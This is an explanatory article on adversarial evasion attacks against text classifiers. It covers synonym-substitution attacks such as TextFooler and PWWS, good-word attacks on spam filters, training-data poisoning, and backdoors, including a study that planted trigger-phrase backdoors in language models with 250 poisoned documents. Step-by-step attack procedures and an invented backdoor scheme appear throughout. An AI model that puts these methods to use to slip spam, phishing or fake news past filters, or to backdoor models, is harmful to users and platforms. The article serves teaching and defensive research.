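# Evasion attacks on text classifiers: how small edits that keep the meaning change a trained model's answer

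## What is an evasion attack on a text classifier?

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam for an email, toxic or not toxic for a comment, or positive or negative for a film review. In an evasion attack, someone edits a text so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label, while a human reader would still give it the right one. The attack leaves the classifier unchanged, unlike a poisoning attack, in which the attacker tampers with the data the model learns from. Researchers call the edited text an adversarial example and the classifier under attack the target model.

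The idea of an evasion attack is older than today's neural networks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it to 1988, and to work in 2004 that demonstrated adversarial examples for the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. The term "adversarial example" came about a decade later from research on images, and part of its original meaning does not apply to text.

### From words to a label

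A classifier first converts text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens (whole words, or pieces of rarer words) and looks up an embedding for each. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word, and words used in similar ways have similar embeddings. In the lecture slides *Attacks in NLP* (姜, 2022), the sentence "I highly recommend it" enters the model as four vectors. The layers of the network then combine the vectors, and the last layer outputs one score per label. The common "base" version of BERT, a Google language model that is the usual target in this research, has 12 such layers and about 110 million adjustable numbers.

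A text classifier outputs the label with the highest score. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) explains that when there are only two labels, the gap between their scores measures how far the text is from an error. The paper's attack shrinks that gap until the correct label no longer has the higher score. The decision boundary is the set of points where the gap is zero. The classifier outputs "positive" on one side of the boundary and "negative" on the other.

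Changing a single word can be enough to move a text across the classifier's decision boundary. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software library for running such attacks, gives the example of a short film review, "Perfect performance by the actor". A BERT-based classifier labels it positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" makes the same classifier label it negative with 100% confidence. High confidence in the original answer therefore does not mean that the boundary is many edits away.

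### The formal definition

Write F for the classifier and x for a text that it labels correctly. The attacker looks for another text x′ such that

F(x′) ≠ F(x), and C₁(x, x′), C₂(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) all hold.

Each C is a constraint, a yes-or-no test that the edited text must pass to count. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives this general form and sorts the constraints into four linguistic families. The details vary by attack. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the widely used attack TextFooler, requires a minimum similarity, Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where Sim is an automatic similarity score and ε is a threshold that the attacker picks. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds a budget B, the largest number of queries the attacker may make, where a query is one text submitted to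 the target model to see its output.

The constraints stand in for asking a person whether they would still give x′ the original label, which a program can't do thousands of times per text. Even good constraints can be wrong. In *Reevaluating*, Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label, in which case the classifier would be right to change its answer.

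### Why there is no invisible edit

The definition is easier to satisfy with images, because an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reproduces a well-known example in which a classifier mistakes a photograph of a pig for an airliner after such a change.

Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. For example, there is no word a hundredth of the way from "recommend" to "advocate". An attacker could add a little noise to the embedding of "recommend", but the result would normally not match any word, so nobody could type it into a review. Any edit to the text therefore replaces, adds or removes something, and a reader who compares the two versions can see it. Edits to character codes are a partial exception. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and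 colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that inserts zero-width characters or swaps letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, so that the text looks the same on the screen but the model receives a different string.

Other attacks can only keep the text similar to the original, rather than identical. "Similar" commonly means one of two things, and they call for quite different constraints. Some attacks aim for visual similarity, changing a few characters in ways that pass as typing errors. Others aim for similarity of meaning, using synonyms or paraphrases.

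### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues' TextAttack library divides an attack on a text model into four components: a goal, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. Other researchers can recombine these components. The five-word review illustrates all four.

The goal is the condition for success. Here the label has to stop being "positive".

The transformation generates candidate edits. One popular choice replaces a word with one of its neighbours in embedding space, so "Perfect" might become "Spotless" or "Flawless". But words that occur in the same contexts lie close together even when their meanings differ, and Roth and colleagues give "fast" and "slow" as an example. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted after training to pull synonyms together and push other related words apart. Other transformations take suggestions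 from a language model, delete words, or swap characters.

The constraints are tests that each candidate must pass. One test requires the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, so "Perfection performance by the actor" would fail. Other common tests cap the share of words changed, count grammar errors, or compare the original and edited sentences using a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. The attacks in the library also don't change stop words such as "by" and "the".

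That leaves three words to change, and the search method determines which combinations to try. Jin and colleagues allow 50 candidates per word, so even this review has 51³ = 132,651 versions, counting the original. A review with ten changeable words has more than 10¹⁷, too many for any attacker to try them all. TextFooler ranks the words by their influence on the score and starts with the most influential. Singh and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm, which keeps 60 edited versions at a time, combines the more promising ones and makes further edits to the results.

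An experiment that left out the search shows how much it matters. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a spam classifier to 98.75% accuracy, then applied a fixed series of edits to a small set of spam messages: a zero for an "o", extra spaces, a polite closing phrase. None of the messages flipped to "not spam". They also found that small pixel changes cut a digit classifier's accuracy from 98.63% to 1.72%, and they conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is image or text. That conclusion seems too strong to me, because the digit attack used the model's gradients to choose its changes, while the spam edits used no information about the model.

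### What the attacker wants and what the attacker sees

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label. Suppose a classifier sorts news into world, sports, business and science. An attack that changes a science story's label to "sports" succeeds if it is untargeted but fails if its target was "business". Roth and colleagues describe an untargeted attacker as moving the text toward the nearest decision boundary and a targeted attacker as moving it toward a specific one. A classifier with two labels has only one boundary, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

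Attacks also differ in what the attacker can observe, and four levels of access cover most of the literature.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself, including its gradients. A gradient measures how the model's error would change if each number in the input changed slightly, so a single computation estimates the effect of every possible word swap. Few real attackers have this access, but the main reason to study white-box attacks, according to NIST, is that they test a system against the worst case.

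In a score-based attack, the attacker submits texts and sees the classifier's confidence scores. This is slower because each swap requires a query, but if an edit lowers the confidence in the original answer from 99% to 80%, the attacker knows it helped.

In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's label, such as "positive" or "negative". Until the label changes, the attacker can't tell edits that bring the text closer to the decision boundary from edits that do nothing. Liang and colleagues call this setting the most restrictive and the most realistic.

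In a transfer attack, the attacker edits a text until a substitute model misclassifies it, then submits the text to the real target, hoping the target will make the same mistake.

The names vary between papers. "Soft-label" usually means score-based, and "hard-label" or "decision-based" means label-only. "Black-box" may mean anything short of white-box. For example, Jin and colleagues call TextFooler a black-box attack, although it uses confidence scores throughout.

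### How to measure success

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on MR, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. The second figure, called after-attack accuracy, is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

The attack success rate has a different denominator. An attacker has no reason to edit a text that the classifier already gets wrong, so the formula in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) counts only the texts that were right to begin with. For every 1,000 sentences, BERT got 860 right before the attack and 115 after it. The attack therefore broke 745 out of 860:

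(86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0 = 86.6%

TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words on average, or between three and four words in a 20-word sentence, and made 166 queries per text. A sentence encoder scored the similarity between the original and edited sentences at 0.65, where 1 would mean identical vectors. Recent papers often also measure fluency, by checking how predictable the edited text is to a language model, and count new grammar errors. *LBA* (2026) also has GPT-4o label the edited texts to check whether the original label still fits.

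These numbers are old, but newer models of the same type have the same weakness. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) ran TextFooler against undefended versions of BERT and two successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. On one dataset, the attack cut the three models' accuracy from between 91.5% and 95.2% to between 6.6% and 8.6%.

### Why one figure is not enough

After-attack accuracy reflects both the errors an attack causes and the mistakes the model already made. In one run in the TextAttack documentation, a classifier built on an older type of network got 43 of 200 reviews wrong before the attack. The attack then caused errors on 128 of the other 157, for a success rate of 81.5% and an after-attack accuracy of 14.5%. Dividing all 171 errors by all 200 reviews would give 85.5%, but that figure counts the 43 errors the attack did not cause. Wang and Lin warn that, conversely,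 a low success rate means little if the model was poor before the attack.

The share of words changed matters just as much. An attacker who may change every word can flip the classifier's answer every time by replacing a positive review with a negative one, but that doesn't preserve the meaning. In the best case that Singh and colleagues report, their genetic algorithm cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while a rival attack called BAE cut it to 27.6%. Those are success rates of about 92% and 64%. But the genetic algorithm changed nearly twice as many words and placed no constraint on part of speech or similarity, so the accuracy figures alone can't establish whether it searches better or just makes looser edits.

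Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for an earlier genetic attack, but the comparison was misleading because TextFooler also accepted looser synonyms. In *Reevaluating*, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences, using the same constraints for both, first TextFooler's and then a stricter set.

| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
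|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's ranking | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | TextFooler's ranking | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic algorithm | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The older genetic search succeeds slightly more often both times but uses far more queries. Changing the search method moved the success rate by less than four points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80. Small differences between papers deserve little weight, because the success rate for the same TextFooler attack on BERT with the MR dataset is 86.6% when calculated from Jin and colleagues' figures, 88.7% in the TextAttack paper's rerun and 91.1% here.

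The share of words changed should be reported with the attack's success rate. Researchers usually average this share over successful attacks, so an attack that succeeds only on easy texts can appear to change very few words. To account for this, *LBA* excludes attacks whose success rate is more than 20% below the others from its comparison of text quality, and compares the rest at the same query budget.

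An average also combines different kinds of error, and some can be easier to cause than others. On a dataset of real and fake news articles, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake and much harder to make it label a fake article as real. Someone who wants to get a fabricated story past the filter needs the second kind of error, and the overall after-attack accuracy of 19.3% does not measure how often that happens.

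## How does evasion differ from poisoning the training data?

A spammer can attempt both evasion and poisoning by sending email. Each message is an attempt to evade the current filter, and it may also end up in the data that trains the next filter, where it can poison that training.

### How a spam filter weighs words

The standard spam filter of the early 2000s, according to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), was naive Bayes. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email, and uses those counts to score new messages:

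score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. The sum runs over the words in the message, and P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. Each word therefore has a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate email. The filter labels a message as spam if the score is above a threshold. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of each other, a false assumption that lets the filter add up their weights.

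Suppose a filter trained on 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones has a threshold of zero. The numbers are invented, and the weights are natural logarithms.

| Word | Spam messages with the word | Legitimate messages with the word | Weight | Weight after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 200 | 10 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| cheap | 150 | 30 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| meeting | 20 | 200 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
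| agenda | 5 | 100 | −3.0 | +0.5 |

A message containing "cheap pills" scores 1.6 + 3.0 = 4.6, so the filter blocks it. To evade the filter, the spammer adds "meeting agenda" at the bottom. The score falls to −0.7 and the message gets through. The filter's weights haven't changed, so the next "cheap pills" message without the extra words still scores 4.6.

To poison the filter, the attacker instead sends 200 messages that contain "meeting" and "agenda". The recipients correctly report them as spam, and the filter retrains on all 1,200 spam messages. "Agenda" now occurs in 17% of spam but only 10% of legitimate email, so its weight becomes positive. A colleague's email about a "meeting agenda", which the attacker has not altered, used to score −5.3. It now scores +0.6, including 0.2 for the larger share of spam overall, and goes to the spam folder.

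### Finding words that get spam delivered

How well evasion works depends on how much the spammer knows about the filter's weights. Dalvi and colleagues calculated the best attack for a spammer who knows all of them, which is to add the words with the most negative weights first. Their naive Bayes filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message.

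Real spammers have to guess a filter's weights or discover them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how hard that is. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 emails labeled by Hotmail volunteers. Both filters add up weights, but maximum entropy training sets them jointly to predict the labels as well as possible. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate email, which is a high rate, but the filters were even easier to fool at 5%. They then estimated how many extra words would get half of the blocked spam delivered.

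Adding random dictionary words made an email look more like spam on average, because spammers were already padding their messages with them. Common English words helped, but it took at least 845 of them. The best method without feedback was to choose words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam. With the right source of text, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

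A spammer who can send test messages and see whether the filter blocks them needs far fewer words. But this is a label-only attack, so testing words on a typical spam message would reveal little: adding "meeting" to "cheap pills" lowers the score from 4.6 to 2.3, and the label is still "spam". Lowd and Meek's method therefore begins by building a message that is only barely spam:

1. Take one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks.
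2. Remove words from the accepted message that the blocked one lacks, one at a time, and submit each version to the filter.
3. If the filter still accepts the message, add the blocked message's words, again one at a time.
4. Stop when the label changes to "spam". The last two versions differ by a single word, so the final one is probably just over the threshold.
5. Add each dictionary word in turn to this barely-spam message. Any word that changes the label back is a good word.

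The spammer needed 59 words found this way against naive Bayes and 20 against maximum entropy, and finding them took about 3,100 and 4,300 queries, respectively. A longer search that also ranked the good words by strength reduced these numbers to 29 and 9 words but took more than 60,000 queries. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

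The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31% less spam when nobody was attacking it. But a spammer who could send test queries could fool it more easily, because its most negative weight was nearly five times as large as the other filter's. In the companion work *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek proved that any filter that adds up weights for the words present has this weakness. An attacker who sees only the filter's labels can get a message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially.

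Good words also work against newer models. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, found 11 such words by attacking an older type of classifier, then inserted them after the first sentence of spam emails. The share of spam that a BERT-based filter missed rose from 1.2% to 34.5%. When they put the words at the very beginning, the filter missed all the spam. This second result is weaker evidence, because the filter read only the first 32 tokens of each email and the added words may simply have pushed the spam past that limit.

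### Spoiling the training data

In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, described an attack on the training of SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. Like naive Bayes, SpamBayes scores words by counting them in spam and legitimate email, but it combines the scores differently. The researchers limited their attacker, who could write the body of an email but not its headers, and whose emails were always correctly labelled as spam in the training data.

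Each attack email contained a long list of ordinary words. The most effective practical list held the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When these emails made up 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate email. Most users would then switch the filter off, which would let all the spam in.

The 1% figure understates the attack's size because it is a share of messages, not words. At 2%, the attack emails contained more than six times as much text as the original training set, and an administrator could easily notice emails that large.

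A second attack was harder to spot. Suppose a company wants a customer to miss a rival's bid for a contract. It sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees, so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. In a test on 20 target emails, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time.

### The two attacks side by side

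| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The attacker can send the filter a message; test queries help | The attacker can get messages or labels into the training data |
| Timing | After training | Before training or between rounds of retraining |
| Scope | Only the messages that the attacker edits | Any later message with the affected words, including other people's |
| Persistence | The same trick works until the filter changes | The damage lasts until someone removes the bad data or newer data outweighs it |
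| Traces | Out-of-place words in a message, or a burst of test queries | Unusual training examples, and sometimes a drop in accuracy |
| Remedy | Retrain on the edited messages, limit test queries | Screen the training data, test each new model before release |

NIST considers poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. Spam filters are an exception, since they keep learning from email that strangers send and from the labels that users give it. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to poison Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". Unlike Nelson and colleagues' attacker, these spammers supplied false labels and aimed to get spam delivered.

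A defence against one attack may do nothing against the other. Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which trains small filters with and without a suspect email and discards the email if including it causes too many errors. In their experiment, it caught every dictionary email and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it can't stop an evasive email, which fools the filter without entering the training data. It also failed against the attack on a rival's bid, because that attack targets a future email that the defence can't include in its checks.

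Bursztein's advice also differs for the two attacks. Against evasion, he recommends giving attackers little feedback, slowing down their tests and combining several kinds of detector. Against poisoning, he recommends limiting how much training data any small group of users can contribute, comparing each new model with the previous one, and requiring it to pass a fixed set of test examples.

### When evasive email becomes training data

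Evasive messages can also poison a filter that is retrained on them, even if the spammer never intended that. In the invented example, the 200 poisonous messages could have been successful evasions that users reported. After retraining, the padded message "cheap pills meeting agenda" scores almost 5 instead of −0.7, so the filter blocks it again. But with the new weights, the filter also sends the colleague's email to the spam folder.

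*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) distinguishes a filter trained on clean email from one whose training email also contains added good words. The second filter can learn to recognise the added words if spammers follow a consistent pattern.

Lowd and Meek's results show how much retraining can help. They padded spam with words from a list of 1,000, adding one at a time until the message got through or they had added 100. With their best list, the attack reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87% for a naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for a maximum entropy filter. They then retrained both filters on correctly labeled padded messages, an early form of adversarial training, and the filters again blocked about as much spam as they had without an attack. However, the spammer in this test kept using the same word list,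 so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly a spammer could find new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster.

Dalvi and colleagues studied this contest as a game. In their simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message delivered and loses one point for each added word. The filter loses one point for letting spam through and between 10 and 1,000 for blocking a legitimate email. Their filter calculates which spam messages an optimal spammer could have turned into the email it received, and counts the probabilities of those messages as evidence of spam. It missed 93 of 481 spam messages and blocked no legitimate email, while an ordinary filter, which does not account for the spammer's strategy, missed all 481. Their method assumes that each side knows how the other gains and loses points, and that nobody has tampered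 with the original training data.

The game between the spammers and the filter also ran for several rounds. Once spammers had used the good words heavily, retraining made the filter treat those words as suspicious, so the spammers switched to others. The abandoned words then became rare in spam and useful to the spammers again. The filter's results alternated between two levels and never settled.

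### Why "Bayesian poisoning" is a confusing name

People who write about spam often use "Bayesian poisoning" for both attacks. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, divides it into type I attacks, which try to get spam delivered, and type II attacks, which try to make the filter block legitimate email. (Statisticians use the numbers the other way round: blocking a legitimate email is usually a type I error.)

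This division is based on the attacker's goal, which doesn't determine the method. In his own experiment, Graham-Cumming got spam delivered by poisoning a filter that automatically retrained on every message it classified. He sent it extra spam messages that each contained a single random eight-letter word. These increased the amount of spam in the training data, so each real spam word appeared in a smaller share of the spam and lost some of its weight. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered, and he called the attack impractical.

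A clearer test is whether the attack works by changing what the filter has learned. Padding a message with good words is evasion, even if the spammer hides them from the reader, as in some recent phishing emails. It becomes poisoning only if the filter later trains on the message and learns a wrong association from it. By the same test, Tang and Li's "data poisoning" experiments aren't poisoning, because the filters were trained on one collection of messages and tested on another, and nobody tampered with the training data.

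### Backdoors

A backdoor attack combines the two methods. The attacker first poisons the training data so that the model learns to react to a trigger, such as a rare word, and later adds the trigger to a text to get the wrong answer. For example, a spammer could invent the word "zorvex", send it in harmless-looking emails and have accomplices report them as "not spam". The filter would give "zorvex" a strongly negative weight, and the spammer could add it to any spam message. The attacker thus creates a weakness instead of having to find an existing one, as in an ordinary evasion attack. The model behaves normally on text without the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem.

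NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. A test by the security company Kaspersky suggests that some backdoors don't require control of the test data. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the company poisoned its own model for quarantining suspicious emails, which reads technical headers rather than the message text, to make it quarantine a particular firm's legitimate emails. When the fake spam only imitated the firm's headers, it had to make up more than 5% of the training data, or over 5 million emails in a set of 100 million. When the fake headers also contained a timestamp matching the day of the model's release, 0.1% was enough. The firm's own email program would add the matching timestamp on that day, so the attacker wouldn't have to edit anything at test time.

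The model's usual accuracy measures barely changed in either case. Kaspersky developed a statistical method that compares the old and new models' predictions, and it caught most of the attacks. But when the researchers set the timestamp a year ahead, no test before release revealed the backdoor.

The success of a poisoning attack may also depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models, rather than text classifiers, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

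In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Retraining on correctly labelled examples of the attack worked well against spam padded with good words, which people can report when it reaches their inboxes. It is harder to do against a backdoor because a defender may not see the trigger before the attacker uses it.

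## How does a synonym attack choose which words to change?

A synonym attack replaces words already in the text, so the attacker has to decide which words to change and what to change them to. TextFooler uses the classifier's confidence scores to help make both decisions. Many later attacks follow the same two steps but carry them out differently.

### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler first measures how much each word matters to the classifier. It deletes one word at a time, submits the shortened text and records how the scores change. Write F_Y(X) for the classifier's score for the correct label Y on the text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the importance of w is the drop in the score:

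I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to some other label Z, the formula adds the rise in the score for Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

With two labels whose scores add up to 1, the extra term just doubles the drop. The ranking of the words stays the same, because a deletion that changes the label already causes a bigger drop than one that doesn't. The term can affect the ranking only when there are three or more labels.

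Jin and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. Rank the words by importance and remove the stop words.
2. Take the top word and find up to 50 near neighbours in an embedding space built for synonyms. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way.
3. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining neighbour into the text, and discard it if a sentence encoder gives the new text too low a similarity score.
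5. Submit the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them change the label, output the one most similar to the original text and stop.
6. Otherwise, keep the swap that lowers the correct label's score the most, and repeat from step 2 with the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words to change. Suppose the classifier gives the text "A charming story with a superb cast" a score of 0.96 for "positive". The scores here and below are invented.

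| Deleted word | "Positive" score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| charming | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| cast | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| story | 0.95 | 0.01 |

TextFooler starts with "superb". The part-of-speech filter removes "superbly", and four candidates pass both filters: "fantastic" (0.98), "magnificent" (0.97), "wondrous" (0.88) and "sumptuous" (0.71). None of them changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "sumptuous", which has the lowest score, and moves on to "charming". This time the candidates that pass are "delightful" (0.80), "lovely" (0.74), "quaint" (0.42) and "cutesy" (0.25). Both "quaint" and "cutesy" change the label to "negative". "Cutesy" lowers the score further, but TextFooler chooses "quaint" because it keeps the sentence more similar to the original. The output is "A quaint story with a sumptuous cast".

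This took 16 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions (TextFooler scores the stop words before it removes them) and eight for the candidates. Even if all 50 neighbours of all four words had passed the filters, the attack would have needed only 208 queries, far fewer than the roughly 6.8 million possible combinations. The drawback is that TextFooler never revisits earlier replacements, so it doesn't check whether "quaint" would have been enough without "sumptuous".

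### What the ranking achieves

Jin and colleagues' 2019 results on BERT cover five datasets. IMDB contains whole film reviews rather than the single sentences in MR.

| Dataset | Words per text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News (topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
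| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The attack changed a much smaller share of the words on IMDB than on MR, but IMDB reviews are longer, so this came to about 13 words per review, compared with three or four on MR. The number of queries grew a little more slowly than the length of the text. Older networks did even worse than BERT. The attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 89.2% to zero by changing 3.5% of the words.

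To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues picked words at random, but changed the same share of words and chose substitutes the same way. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News. On MR, the random version succeeded on 21% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 87% when the attack used the ranking.

The order in which words are changed matters less if the attacker can change more of them. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced a rival attack called PWWS and compared its word ranking with changing words in reading order. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, the ranking reduced accuracy only slightly further, to 5.5% compared with 10.0% for reading order. But reading order changed 15.1% of the words and the ranking only 3.8%, so a good ranking mostly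 reduces the number of edits needed.

### Other ways to score a word

Deleting a word can change the meaning of the words around it. For example, deleting "hardly" from "hardly dull" reverses the meaning, so "hardly" gets a high importance score. But replacing it with "barely" or "scarcely" would probably have little effect on the classifier's answer. *SEP-Attack* (2026) argues that TextFooler's scores are inaccurate because deletion ignores such changes in meaning.

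PWWS deals with this by testing the synonyms before it ranks the words. It calculates a priority for each word:

H(w) = softmax(S)(w) × ΔP(w)

S(w), the word's saliency, is how far the correct label's score drops when a marker for "unknown word" replaces the word. The softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. ΔP(w) is the largest drop that any of the word's synonyms causes. "Hardly" would have a high saliency but a low ΔP, so it would move down the list. Against the convolutional network, ranking by saliency alone changed 14.4% of the words, while PWWS changed 3.8%. Against a second type of network, the gap was smaller, at 4.7% versus 3.4%. PWWS also has to try every synonym of every word before it makes its first edit.

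Other researchers have tried to rank the words with fewer queries, since deleting words one at a time takes 215 queries on an average IMDB review before the first swap. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, first delete whole sentences to find the one that matters most, then look for the most important words inside it. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, their best setting reduced the average from 425 queries to 362. The success rate fell only from 99% to 98%, but the attack changed 9% of the words instead of 7%.

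The same setting didn't reduce the number of queries against a classifier built on Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. It took 454 queries, while deleting words one at a time took 430. The older method still succeeded on 98% of the reviews that this newer model had classified correctly.

### How strict the filters are

Without the sentence similarity check, TextFooler fools the classifier more often but preserves meaning less well. Jin and colleagues found that removing the check lowered BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the average similarity score from 0.65 to 0.58. In one review that mentions "melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the check and with "mise" when it didn't. Even "spot" is wrong, because *Melrose Place* is the name of a television series.

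The filters in the released program differ from those in the paper. TextAttack's version of the attack, which follows the released program, requires a word similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.7. It also allows a noun to replace a verb. This may explain an error that Jin and colleagues report, in which "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle".

The sentence check measures the angle between two sentence vectors. The original program leaves out a division by π, which makes the check stricter. It allows an angle of about 29 degrees, while the correct formula with the same threshold would allow 90. But TextAttack's version compares each new text with the one before it, not with the original, so small changes can add up. In principle, three swaps could turn the vector by 86 degrees. The check also doesn't apply to texts of fewer than 15 words, such as the invented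 review above.

### Where the substitutes come from

TextFooler takes a word's neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) adjusted the embeddings using 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. That averages less than one listed synonym per word, so most of a word's 50 nearest neighbours still depend on how words are used.

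The embeddings also have one vector per spelling, whatever the word means in a particular sentence. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because to show something can mean to give evidence of it. Similarly, a neighbour of "poor" is "broke", which doesn't work in a complaint about poor service. The candidates for "on" that *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists from this source include "pertaining", "circa", the French "sur" and the Spanish "sobre". (TextFooler itself would skip "on" as a stop word.)

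PWWS uses WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Its synonyms are usually closer in meaning, but there are only about three per word in film reviews, and they can still have the wrong tone. In one review that the classifier had labelled positive with 97% confidence, PWWS changed "this movie was funny" to "this movie was laughable", and the label became negative. A reader might well agree with the new label for that phrase, though the review goes on to recommend the film.

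PWWS also replaces names, using the most common name of the same type that doesn't occur in texts with the correct label. If it replaces a place name, for example, the sentence remains grammatical but now refers to a different place.

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, choose substitutes using HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. One word can replace another if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. This gives 11 to 14 substitutes per word on their datasets. For "pie", in a sentence about a woman breaking a pie dish, WordNet has no synonyms, while HowNet offers more than 60 substitutes, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". Zang and colleagues consider many of these appropriate. The substitutes keep the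 sentence's sentiment but name different foods, so the attack preserves the label better than the meaning.

Masked language models such as BERT learn to fill in missing words, so they can suggest substitutes that fit the rest of the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and uses BERT to fill the gap. In the paper's example, TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", which is much more natural.

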